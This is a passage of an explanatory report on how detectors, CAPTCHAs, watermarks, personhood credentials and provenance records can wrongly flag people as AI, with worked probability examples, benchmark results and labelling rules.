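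The proposers would handle individual errors through appeals, and their paper calls for fallback procedures that are easy to use and well tested before launch. Appeals would matter more under this scheme than on today's internet, where someone whom a website suspends by mistake can open another account with a new email address. A personhood credential limited to one per person would prevent that, just as it is meant to stop fraudsters from returning. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* warns that biometric errors may exclude people permanently, because nobody can replace an iris as they would a password.

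The proposers also say that exclusion is less likely if websites use credentials only for optional extras and leave the basic service open to all. But Mind Matters (2024) predicts that voluntary credentials would gradually become mandatory, and Stanley (2023) told a committee of the US Congress that digital identity systems could lead to "an explosion in identification demands". World's pitch to employers shows one way this could happen. An employee whose boss has installed an Orb in the office may be free to refuse in theory, but will worry about how refusing would look.

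A court and a regulator have questioned how freely people consent to these schemes. Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data that World had collected, because the project had obtained consent by handing out its cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy commission likewise found that paying people in tokens amounted to "undue influence".

Adler and colleagues cite a result from economics about voluntary disclosure. If trustworthy people can easily prove that they are trustworthy, most will, and others will start to suspect anyone who doesn't. Adler and colleagues present this as an advantage for dealing with AI agents, because agents without a real person behind them would stand out. But the same reasoning applies to people who cannot get a credential, which supports the critics' case. Elsewhere in the paper, they concede that others might discount what unverified people write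 or label it disinformation. This suspicion grows as more people enrol, so a scheme that reaches 99% of the population could leave the remaining 1% worse off than they would be if it reached only half.

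## Do these errors grow as AI models improve?

The rate at which a text detector flags human writing depends only on the human texts, the detector and its threshold, so a better AI model cannot directly raise it. But as models improve, whoever runs the detector may have to choose between missing more AI text and flagging more human writing. Since 2023 the makers of the best detectors have reduced both errors on ordinary AI text, and have mostly accepted misses when a model imitates a person's style. False positives could still grow if people start to write more like chatbots. Errors in CAPTCHAs are more likely to grow as models improve, because websites respond by changing the test that everyone has to pass.

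### A limit on every detector

Total variation distance measures how different two sources of text are. For any collection of possible texts, each source has some chance of producing a text in that collection. The distance is the largest gap between the two sources' chances across all collections. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's essays are plain and 30% ornate, while 20% of students' essays are plain and 80% ornate, and the essays differ in no other way. A detector that flags every plain essay catches 70% of the chatbot's essays and wrongly flags 20% of the students'. The difference between these rates is 50 percentage points, the largest any detector could achieve, so the total variation distance between the chatbot's and students' essays is 0.5.

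Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this distance to limit what any detector can achieve. A detector with a fixed threshold picks out a collection of texts, namely those it flags. Its true positive rate, the share of AI text it catches, is the chance that an AI text belongs to that collection. Its false positive rate is the chance that a human text does. The gap between the two rates cannot be larger than the largest gap for any collection, so

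true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

To catch 90% of AI text while flagging only 1% of human text, a detector therefore needs a distance of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues also derive a limit that covers all thresholds. If the distance is D, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one is at most ½ + D − D²/2. At a distance of 0.2, this limit is 68%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

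Whether detection gets harder over time depends on whether the distance between human and AI text shrinks. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models advance, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with text from the web, and the estimated distance fell as the model grew. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which discards most of what makes a style recognisable. In the second, they trained small networks on artificial data for which they could calculate the distance exactly, and it was again smaller for larger networks.

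These models learned only to imitate a body of text. Companies also train chatbots to write answers that people rate highly, which can give a chatbot its own style. A more capable chatbot therefore may not write more like an ordinary person than its predecessor did, unless a user asks it to.

### The choice between two errors

The table models a hypothetical detector that gives every text a score. Scores for human texts form a bell curve, and scores for AI texts form another with the same spread but a higher average. The table shows what happens as the two averages move closer together. The distance between them is in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread.

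| Distance between averages | Total variation distance | AI text caught if 1% of human text is flagged | Human text flagged if the catch rate stays at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 95% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 75% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 9% | 75% |

(The last column uses the unrounded catch rate from the first row, 95.3%.)

Suppose a new model moves the AI curve from four standard deviations away from the human curve to two. The human curve stays where it was, so a school that keeps its threshold still flags 1% of human essays but now catches only 37% of AI essays. To catch as many as before, it would have to lower the threshold until it also flags 37% of human essays. The extra harm to honest writers comes from lowering the threshold, which a vendor could also do on the school's behalf in a software update.

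The example also shows that the limit can be higher than any detector can reach. At a distance of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 1%, the inequality allows a catch rate of up to 69%, but the best possible detector for these two curves reaches only 37%.

### How much more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but reject the pessimistic conclusion. A social network that suspects an account can examine hundreds of posts instead of one. If the posts all come independently from the same source, the distance between the human and AI collections approaches 1 as the number of posts grows, unless the two sources are exactly alike. Detection is therefore possible, though it may take a lot of text. The number of posts needed grows with 1/D², where D is the distance for a single post, so halving D roughly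 quadruples the number needed.

The average score of four independent texts varies half as much as a single score. If the bell curves for human and AI scores are two standard deviations apart for single texts, they are four apart for averages of four, and the detector can again catch 95% of AI writing while flagging 1% of human writing.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. They built a simple classifier and measured how often it ranked an AI sample above a human one. It did so 73% of the time with one passage per sample and 97% with two. Existing detectors improved from about 50% to about 90% on the same measure as passages grew longer. Paraphrasing the AI text lowered the scores by roughly 15%, but longer passages still helped. The newest models in these tests were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, both from 2023.

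This result is little help to a teacher who has only one short essay. The sentences in an essay are also not independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues show in a second theorem that related passages add less information, so the detector needs more of them. The result also assumes that all the text comes from a single source, which is false if a student writes four essays and has a chatbot write the fifth.

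Checking more text makes a false flag more likely for some honest writers. In the earlier example, where the curves are two standard deviations apart, suppose that one person's essays score on average 1.5 standard deviations above the human average, with the usual spread. With a threshold that flags 1% of typical human essays, a single essay by this person has a 20% chance of being flagged. If the detector averages four essays and adjusts its threshold to keep the 1% rate, the chance rises to 75%. Averaging reduces the random variation between essays but not the effect of the writer's style, which raises this person's scores.

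### Writers who resemble the machine

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) builds a theory around people who write like chatbots. Sadasivan and Chakraborty and their colleagues treat human writing as one source with known properties. But a university has thousands of students who each write differently, and it usually does not know how a particular student writes. Some students may write much like a chatbot, even if the chatbot never improves.

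Garland applies the same inequality to each student separately. If a detector catches a share β of AI text, and a student's writing lies within distance δ of the AI's output, the detector must flag that student's own work at a rate of at least β − δ. If a share π of all students are that close, the average false positive rate across the university is at least

π × (β − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within a distance of 0.05, and the detector catches 80% of AI text. The average false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%. With one essay each from 10,000 students, that would be about 750 wrong flags. Garland says nobody has measured the inputs, and that the example is meant to show the form of the trade-off, not to predict the outcome at any institution.

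The best detectors allow a rough test. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI text and flags 0.5% of human text, a rate that several of the tests described earlier would support. The formula then implies that at most 0.005 ÷ (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.6%, of writers are within a distance of 0.05, which is one-eighteenth of the share in Garland's example. Even for a much looser distance of 0.5, the limit is 1.1%.

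This calculation applies only to the AI output and the kind of writers in the test. A detector that catches 95% of AI essays written from a basic prompt may catch far fewer when the model is told to imitate a student. A sample of published authors may include nobody who writes like a first-year student summarising an article.

Garland considers a share of 5% to 20% realistic at diverse universities, based on the number of international students and on Liang and colleagues' results for TOEFL essays. But a weak detector can confuse two kinds of text that a better one separates easily. Pangram reports no errors on the same essays, and if that holds up, they were not as close to AI text as Liang and colleagues' results suggested. Garland makes a similar point about how universities might measure this closeness, warning that a classifier's failure to tell two sources apart does not prove that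 they are close.

The theory is more persuasive about individuals than about averages. Suppose a university promises every student a false positive rate below 1%. If the writing of the student most similar to the AI is at a distance of 0.05 from the AI's, the university's detector can catch at most 6% of AI text. There can be such a student even when the average false positive rate is 0.5%.

The task matters as well. Garland expects students and chatbots to write more alike when summarizing a set article in 500 words, because both have few choices to make. A reflection on the student's own experience should leave more room for differences. The same student could therefore face little risk from a detector in one assignment and serious risk in another, which is one reason Garland wants universities to test detectors on separate groups and tasks before using them.

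### What has happened since 2023

For text from ordinary prompts, detectors have become better at recognizing both AI and human writing, which would be unlikely if stronger models had quickly closed the gap between the two. GPTZero, for example, missed about three-quarters of ChatGPT's abstracts in a 2023 test. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, it missed almost nothing that much stronger models wrote from a basic prompt, and it also flagged less human text than in the earlier test.

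Those tests used different texts, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The results are still compatible with the mathematical limit on the best possible detector, because the detectors of 2023 were probably far from that limit and could improve even as the models did. The inequality also works in reverse. If a detector catches 99% of AI text and flags almost no human text, the distance between the two must be close to 1. In mid-2026, software could still recognise ordinary chatbot prose very easily.

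AI text is harder to detect when the model imitates an author's style. All three detectors in Epoch AI's test missed about a tenth or more of these passages. Their makers could catch more of them by lowering the threshold for flagging text, but the detectors would then wrongly flag more human authors. Pangram trains its detector to favour missing AI text over wrongly flagging human writing.

Vendors have commercial reasons to keep that policy, but a customer more worried about cheating may want a different balance. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* argues that growing AI use also increases the pressure to detect it. The piece is a guest post for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, by Do, who runs an education technology company. If universities respond to that pressure by acting on "mixed" verdicts as well as clear ones, false positives will rise even though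 neither the detector nor the students' writing has changed.

A detector that nobody updates will keep flagging the same human essays, however good AI becomes. It will probably also miss more AI text each year, so its flags will become less useful while honest writers face the same risk of being wrongly flagged.

### If people write more like chatbots

Errors can also grow because human writing changes. If people pick up the vocabulary and sentence patterns of the chatbots they read, an unchanged detector will flag more of their own writing. In the bell-curve example, a threshold that flags 1% of human text would flag 3.4% if human writing moved half a standard deviation towards the AI curve, and 9% if it moved a full one. The detector would still catch as much AI text as before, so a vendor that tested only on AI output and old human texts would not notice the extra false positives.

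People read a lot of chatbot prose. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a HEPI poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025. When preparing assessed work, 61% had used an AI assistant to explain concepts and 49% had used AI to summarise an article. More than a third had used AI that year to improve or edit their writing. A student who spent weeks reading AI summaries on a subject would probably pick up some of their phrasing, and could use it in an essay even while writing every word themselves.

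Karr and colleagues found a rise in flags on recent academic abstracts, which fits this idea, but undisclosed AI use could also explain the rise. The evidence that writing has changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that people now write this way unaided.

Whether people who had learned to write more smoothly from a chatbot would be flagged more often depends on the detector. One that tends to flag rough prose, as MAGE may, would flag fewer of them, while one that looks for typical chatbot phrasing would flag more.

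Researchers could settle much of this with supervised exams. They could run the same detector on essays that candidates wrote in exam halls without internet access in 2019 and in 2026, on similar questions. Any rise in flags would reflect changes in the candidates or in how they learned to write, not hidden AI use. Testing companies such as ETS already hold large collections of supervised essays.

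Drift in human writing would also make detectors harder to fix. Pangram's hard-negative mining used human texts from 2021 or earlier, which include nothing by people who learned to write with ChatGPT available. To train a detector on these people's unaided prose, developers need recent writing that they know is human. Supervised exams can provide it, but only in a few genres.

### When more students use AI

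Greater use of AI raises the base rate of AI-written text, which changes the share of flags that are wrong. In HEPI's surveys, the share of undergraduates who put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. The share who used AI in any way for such work rose from just over half to 94%.

These figures are shares of students rather than essays, so someone who pasted in a single paragraph once counts the same as someone who does it every week. A hypothetical example can still show the direction of the effect. If the share of essays written by AI rose from 3% to 12%, and a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the share of its flags that are wrong would fall from 26% to about 8%.

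The number of wrong flags would hardly change if more papers were AI-written. According to Do, Vanderbilt University applied Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of about 1% to the 75,000 papers it had checked in a year, estimated 750 wrong flags, and switched the detector off. That calculation treats every paper as human-written. If 12% had been AI-written, the estimate would have been 660. Each flag would have been more likely to be correct, but almost as many innocent students would have been flagged.

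Stephenson and Armstrong found that fear of being accused of cheating was still among students' most common reasons for avoiding AI, although fewer students cited it than the year before.

As AI use spreads, a correct flag also becomes weaker evidence of misconduct. A quarter of the students had generated text with AI and edited it before including it in assessed work, and Stephenson and Armstrong expect that many courses now encourage or require some use of AI. In such a course, a detector could correctly identify AI text in the work of a student who did what the teacher asked.

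### How well AI now solves CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is useful only if people pass it more often than software does. When AI models pass as often as people, the website has to change the puzzle, check something else or let more bots in. A new puzzle can turn away people who could solve the old one, so progress in AI can increase false positives from CAPTCHAs even if no one changes a threshold.

In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that models from late 2025 had already mastered several older types of CAPTCHA. Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) solved every example of an animal-selection puzzle and 80% to 90% of the examples of a harder logic puzzle. Liu and colleagues argue that even a 50% success rate for software is a critical failure, and that a secure CAPTCHA must keep that rate near zero.

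Liu and colleagues therefore designed 27 new types of puzzle. In a small study, people solved 98.8% of these, taking 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 3.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) with 3.0%. To save money, they tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on only 135 of the 519 puzzles, so GPT-5.2's 5.9% represents eight puzzles.

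The gap partly reflects how the puzzles were chosen. The designers kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. The result shows that designers could still find tasks that were easy for people but hard for models at the start of 2026, but not how long those tasks will stay hard. The models tested are now about a year old.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models available by April 2026 on ten other types of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the CAPTCHAs on plain web pages, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 74% and GPT-5.4 with 70%. Claude's rate fell to 79% on cluttered pages and to 62% on harder versions of five of the types. The weakest model, Qwen-Max, solved only 9% on plain pages, so whether AI could solve these CAPTCHAs depended on the model.

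In another version, a correct answer counted only if the model's actions on the page also fitted the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored highest, at 45%, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 24%. Website operators might conclude from these scores that they should judge visitors' behavior as well as their answers, but the scores don't measure how many people who use a keyboard or assistive software would fail such a check.

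The newest evidence comes from a test of easy questions rather than CAPTCHAs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions, such as counting objects in a picture, following an arrow or reversing a string of letters. In November 2026, the researchers reported that the five best models, all released after July, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People scored 90.8%, but they answered only the 136 original questions from which the researchers made the other versions, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

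| Test | Best model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, new puzzles | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9% |
| Song and colleagues, plain pages | Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 90% |
| Song and colleagues, harder versions | Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 62% |
| Song and colleagues, actions also checked | Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | 45% |
| Kelly and colleagues, easy questions | GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) | 97.8% |

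The rows use different tasks, so they do not show a trend. Like Liu and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues selected their questions for difficulty, keeping only those that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had got wrong at least once. Within months, newer models answered nearly all of them correctly. This filter was much milder than Liu and colleagues' filter, and answering a question about a picture is easier than working through a puzzle on a live page. Even so, a designer who relies on a weakness in today's models should expect to replace the puzzle often.

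A single score still overstates how dependable models are. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and asked how often a model would get every variant right four times in a row. The top five models averaged 86%. This inconsistency would matter to someone who relies on an AI agent, but it does little to protect a website, since a bot needs to pass only once. Even a bot that solves 5.9% of puzzles has a 46% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A limit of three attempts lowers that chance to 17%, but it also shuts out people who need a fourth.

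Software may already do better than people on distorted-text puzzles, the oldest kind. Four of the models that Song and colleagues tested transcribed all of the text correctly, and a fifth transcribed 98%. In the 2023 Mechanical Turk study, people shown the same image of distorted text agreed on the answer at most 93% of the time, even ignoring capitalization. The two studies used different puzzles, but a site that still uses this kind could be turning away more people than capable bots.

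No long-term measurements show whether people now fail CAPTCHAs more often than they used to. Blind people did no better or worse on standard audio puzzles in a 2020 study than in a 2009 one, but both studies predate the models that now solve most older puzzles.

The models' remaining weaknesses could make things worse for blind people. Errors in visual perception caused about 73% of the models' wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. People showed the opposite pattern across the wider set of candidate questions, doing best on vision and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Designers who want people to pass and software to fail therefore have good reason to choose visual tasks, and all 27 of Liu and colleagues' new types are visual. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real websites may need alternatives in other forms. These would have to resist the same models without relying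 on sight, where the models are weakest.

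## Can provenance records protect people from false suspicion?

Designers can set a watermark test to flag only about 3 human texts in 100,000, and a writer's style has little effect on that risk. But finding no watermark does little to clear an honest person, because many AI tools don't add one that others can read. Certificates for human work help their holders but can make everyone else look more suspicious. The EU and California now require AI companies to mark their output, but these rules do little to help someone whose own work carries an AI mark.

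### Two ways to record where content came from

AI companies can mark what their models produce, or people and their devices can certify what they make. Either approach can fail to protect an honest person from false suspicion.

| Approach | How a person looks like a machine | How a machine gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI output | A detector finds a mark in human work, or a small AI edit leaves one | The model adds no mark, or copying removes it |
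| Certifying human work | The person has no certificate, or copying removes it | Someone obtains a certificate for AI work |

Marking machine-made work is safer for honest people than certifying human work, as long as the marks rarely turn up in human work. Some machine-made work goes unnoticed if an AI company doesn't take part in marking, but a camera maker that doesn't take part in certification leaves honest photographers without proof that their photos are real.

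### The green-list test

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to mark text that lets anyone calculate the false positive rate in advance. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. Software uses the previous token to set a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
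3. The software raises the score of every green token. In the paper's main example, this multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about seven.
4. The model picks the next token using the new scores.

The detector needs only the text and the rule for splitting the vocabulary. It recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens.

A person who knows nothing about the lists should pick green about half the time, so a text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text if its count is more than four standard deviations above average, or at least 129 green tokens. Chance alone produces such a count about 3 times in 100,000. The watermarked model averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of its texts.

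At that rate, a university that checked 100,000 human-written papers would wrongly flag about three, compared with about 500 at the rate Turnitin claims for its text detector. The test should also be fairer to people who write in a second language, because a random process decides which words count as evidence of AI. Detectors that rely on the text alone can mistake a small vocabulary for a sign of AI.

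A model has few options for the next word when one word almost has to follow another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Such passages carry a weak watermark or none, so a watermark test misses some AI text, especially when the model reproduces memorised text.

### When the guarantee fails

The calculation treats each token as a separate coin toss, but tokens in repeated phrases are not independent. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the pair appears. Suppose a 200-token human text uses the pair 20 times. Those 20 tokens are all green, and about 90 of the other 180 will be too, so the expected count is 110. The chance of reaching 129 rises from about 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 300. If "Obama" happens to be red, the repetition makes a flag less likely. People who write contracts, lab reports or song lyrics, which often repeat phrases, could face more risk of a false flag than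 novelists.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested this and found that it brought the measured false positive rate close to the calculated one. Each split can also be made to depend on several earlier tokens, because longer phrases repeat less often, but then editing one word changes the lists at several later positions, which weakens the mark. Some repetition always remains, as *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) shows with examples from classic literature.

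Other tests confirm that the uncorrected calculation predicts too few false positives. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found in large-scale experiments that earlier thresholds produced far more false positives than predicted when the predicted rate was very low, and it proposed corrected tests. In *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the green-list test wrongly flagged between 12 and 56 of 500 texts, depending on the threshold. Those thresholds were much looser than four standard deviations, but the error rate was higher than the theory predicted at every one.

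*Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a different watermark on 6,791 answers written by people. The measured false positive rate exceeded the theoretical limit in seven of eight settings. All four versions of the watermark still met a 1% target, but only one met a 0.01% target. The 0.01% result may depend on very few texts, since one wrong flag among 6,791 is already a rate of 0.015%.

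The figure of 3 in 100,000 is also an average over all the ways the generator could split the vocabulary. A company that fixes its rule for splitting it will get the same result every time it tests a given text. If a writer's favourite word pairs happen to be green, their next essay is likely to score high too, so a second flag on the same person is weaker evidence than it seems. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) concludes that green-list schemes don't appear able to keep false positives low for every possible text while still catching the model's own output. It also describes a variant that uses one green list throughout, which would make a writer's choice of vocabulary matter more.

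Each additional test increases the chance of a false match. If a detector checks a long thesis in 400 separate passages, each with a 3 in 100,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, it has about a 1.2% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. The risk is greater if a company gives every customer a separate watermark so that it can trace a text to an account, a use that *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) examines. With 100,000 customers and the same threshold, a human text would match at least one customer's watermark about 95% of the time, if the tests were independent. The company would need a far stricter threshold, and therefore longer texts, before it could fairly name anyone.

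### Quoting and editing AI text

The guarantee covers only text written without knowledge of the green lists, so it doesn't cover an essay that quotes a chatbot, even if the student wrote everything else. At the green rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured, a 1,000-token essay has about an even chance of being flagged if a fifth of it is quoted chatbot text. In a 4,000-token essay, about a tenth gives the same chance. A model did write some of the words, but a teacher who sees only "watermark found" may conclude that it wrote the whole essay. Showing which passages carry the watermark would prevent much of this confusion.

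A person has to edit a lot of the text to remove the mark. The researchers calculated that it would still be clear even if someone who knew the lists changed 200 of 1,000 tokens, choosing the replacements that would weaken the mark most. A writer who starts from a chatbot's draft and changes a fifth of the words should therefore expect the text to be flagged. Whether that flag is a mistake depends on how the school defines AI writing.

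A person who writes the draft and asks a chatbot to correct it faces less risk of false suspicion. When the model copies the person's words, it has few chances to use green ones, so light corrections should leave only a faint watermark, though a full rewrite would leave a strong one. This follows from how the method works, but a school would need to test it on real student drafts before relying on it.

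People can also forge watermarks onto human text, so even a clear mark doesn't prove where the words came from.

### SynthID, the watermark in wide use

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the watermarks should survive cropping, compression and screenshots. The text version runs a small tournament among possible next words, with rules that come from a secret key, instead of using green lists. The detector looks for the traces the tournament leaves.

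Google DeepMind described the text version in the journal Nature in October 2024. The paper reported a live trial on nearly 20 million responses from the company's chatbot, Gemini, in which users rated watermarked answers about as highly as unmarked ones. The trial did not measure how often the detector wrongly flags human writing. The paper's comparisons with other watermarks used a false positive rate of 1%, which is common in research, but a school using that rate would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 human-written papers.

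Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the website checks photos, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. It doesn't check text, so a student accused of using AI to write an essay can't use it.

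Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. But Simons also writes that the tool looks for files that AI created or edited, so a real photograph that someone retouched with AI could also carry the mark.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags no more than 3 in 100,000 human-made files, a researcher would need to test about 100,000 such files without a single error. But *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's website bars bulk queries. Researchers may have better access under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must let independent researchers use their detectors for free and without a limit on requests.

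### What signed metadata records, and how copying removes it

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. A camera, editing program or AI model that follows the standard does three things when it saves a file:

1. It writes statements about the file, such as which device took the picture, when, and which edits followed.
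2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and stores it with the statements.
3. It signs the whole record with a secret key, and a certificate identifies who holds that key.

Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file hasn't changed since the signer made the record. The signature doesn't show that the statements in the record were true. Even a true record can mislead, because a camera that photographs an AI picture on a screen will correctly certify that it took a photograph.

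The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the old metadata, and many websites and messaging apps strip metadata when people upload pictures. Plain text copied from a document can't carry metadata at all. A photographer may publish a certified picture and soon find that most copies have no certificate. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the record may survive but no longer match the image. A viewer might take the resulting warning as a sign of forgery, which would be worse for the photographer than having no record.

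For this reason, the EU's code asks AI companies to mark images, video and audio with both signed metadata, which can carry details, and a watermark in the content itself, which is more likely to survive copying. A person's own photograph usually has no watermark to serve as a backup if the metadata is lost.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began adding the label "Made with AI" to posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It relied on users' disclosures and on standard signals that image software writes into files. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs. One of them, former White House photographer Pete Souza, found it on his photograph of a basketball game. He suspected that the way Adobe's cropping tool saved the file had triggered the label.

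Meta acknowledged that some of these signals came from minor changes, such as retouching with an AI tool. In such cases, the records could accurately show that AI had played some part in the file, but Meta described the picture as made by AI. A better detector would not have helped a photographer who used AI to remove a speck of dust.

In July 2024 Meta changed the label to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that was edited but not generated with AI, and kept it visible on wholly AI-generated content. This made false suspicion less likely, but it also made substantial AI edits to real photographs easier to miss. The complaints don't show how many photographs Meta had mislabelled.

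### What a missing record shows

A scan that finds no AI mark can't prove that a person made the file, as Rijo notes of Google's detector. The file may come from a company the detector doesn't cover or from a model that adds no mark, or it may be a copy that has lost its mark.

A clean scan is stronger evidence that a picture isn't AI-made when more AI content carries a readable mark. Suppose half of 10,000 pictures come from AI, and a detector can find a mark in 60% of the AI pictures. Removing the 3,000 marked pictures leaves 7,000, of which 2,000 are AI-made. The chance that an unmarked picture comes from AI has fallen from 50% to 29%, which helps an honest photographer a little. If the detector could find marks in 95% of AI pictures, the chance would fall to about 5%, and a clean scan would be useful evidence.

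Certificates for human work, by contrast, increase suspicion of people without them. The table again assumes that there are 5,000 human works and 5,000 AI works and that no AI work has a certificate.

| Human works with a certificate | Human works without one | Share of uncertified works that are human |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,500 | 47% |
| 60% | 2,000 | 29% |
| 90% | 500 | 9% |
| 99% | 50 | 1% |

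When few people have certificates, a missing one is almost no evidence that a work came from a machine. But suppose human and machine works are equally common, and 99% of the human works and none of the machine works have certificates. A reader who assumes that an uncertified work came from a machine will then be right about 99% of the time. The people who made the other 1% of human works face growing suspicion as certificates spread, as do people without a personhood credential.

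### Who would lack a certificate

People with older devices would lack certificates for years. California's AB 853 will require makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to support provenance data, but only on devices they first produce for sale on or after 1 January 2028. Someone who buys a phone released in 2027 and keeps it for five years may have no certificates until 2032. People who buy second-hand phones could wait longer, and photographs taken before the change will never get a certificate from the camera.

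Some people need to stay anonymous. A worker who photographs safety violations, or a protester who films the police, may not want a file that records the device and the time. Even without a name, the record can help to identify them if only a few people at the scene had the same model of camera. An employer or government also has reason to dismiss these people's evidence as AI-made.

California's law addresses part of this risk. Under the bill text published by CalMatters (2026), a company's tool for checking AI marks may display personal information only if the person it concerns has agreed. The company must first warn them that they can't withdraw the information from copies already in circulation. These rules protect users of the tool, but not someone whom a newspaper or court expects to reveal where a picture came from.

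Text is also harder to certify than a photograph. A camera can at least certify that light reached its sensor, but no device observes a person composing a sentence. A scheme would have to rely on a named author's word, which is risky for anonymous writers, or on a personhood credential, which shuts out people without documents or access to a scanner. Even a credential would show only that a real person submitted the text, and that person could have pasted it from a chatbot.

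### Human-authorship labels

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Authors declare that a person wrote the text, with an exception for minor help such as spelling and grammar checks, and the Guild licenses them to use the mark.

Such a label is a promise, and a dishonest author can make it as easily as an honest one. It still has some value if breaking it has consequences. A publisher could cancel the contract of an author who signed a false declaration, and the Guild could withdraw the mark. An author who uses the label also commits to a definition of "human", which would prevent some disputes about grammar tools. But the label can't help much after an accusation, because the accuser already doubts the author's word.

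Authors give up little privacy to get a label unless the issuer demands an identity document or drafts. A stricter issuer might run each book through a text detector before granting the label. The detector would wrongly flag some human writers, who would then also be denied the label.

### Writing-process logs

A log of how someone wrote a text gives an accuser more evidence to examine. Word processors can keep old versions of a document, and companies such as Grammarly offer tools that record which parts the writer typed, pasted or generated. William Quarterman, a California student whose work GPTZero flagged in 2023, used this kind of record to clear himself.

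A log shows how someone entered the text, but not where the words came from, because a person can read a chatbot's essay on one screen and type it on another. A history full of false starts, moved paragraphs and changed arguments is less likely to come from such copying than one in which 1,500 finished words appear in order. That kind of revision is strong evidence that the person composed the text, though software or a patient cheat could imitate it.

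An honest writer's log can also look suspicious. Dictation software may insert whole sentences at once, which looks like pasting. Some people draft by hand, or write in one program and submit from another, as Rignol says he did at Yale. A student on a shared or borrowed computer may lose the history altogether.

A missing log is damaging only if most honest people have one. Suppose 20% of honest students and 2% of cheating students can produce a convincing log. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Producing a log multiplies the odds of innocence by 10, while failing to produce one lowers them by only about a fifth. If universities pushed everyone to keep logs, the shares might rise to 80% and 10%. Producing a log would then multiply the odds of innocence by 8, and failing to produce one would cut them by more than three-quarters. A university that makes logging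 common therefore protects most honest students but leaves those without logs worse off.

Provenance records can greatly reduce a writer's privacy. A full log contains everything the writer deleted, including private thoughts and abandoned opinions, as well as the hours they work and how often they stop. For a journalist or a nurse, drafts may also contain other people's confidential information. A student who keeps the log on their own computer, and shows it to one investigator only if a dispute arises, gives up much less privacy than one whose university collects every keystroke. However, that student must have thought to keep a log before the dispute arose.

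### What the labelling laws require

The table shows when the main rules apply.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
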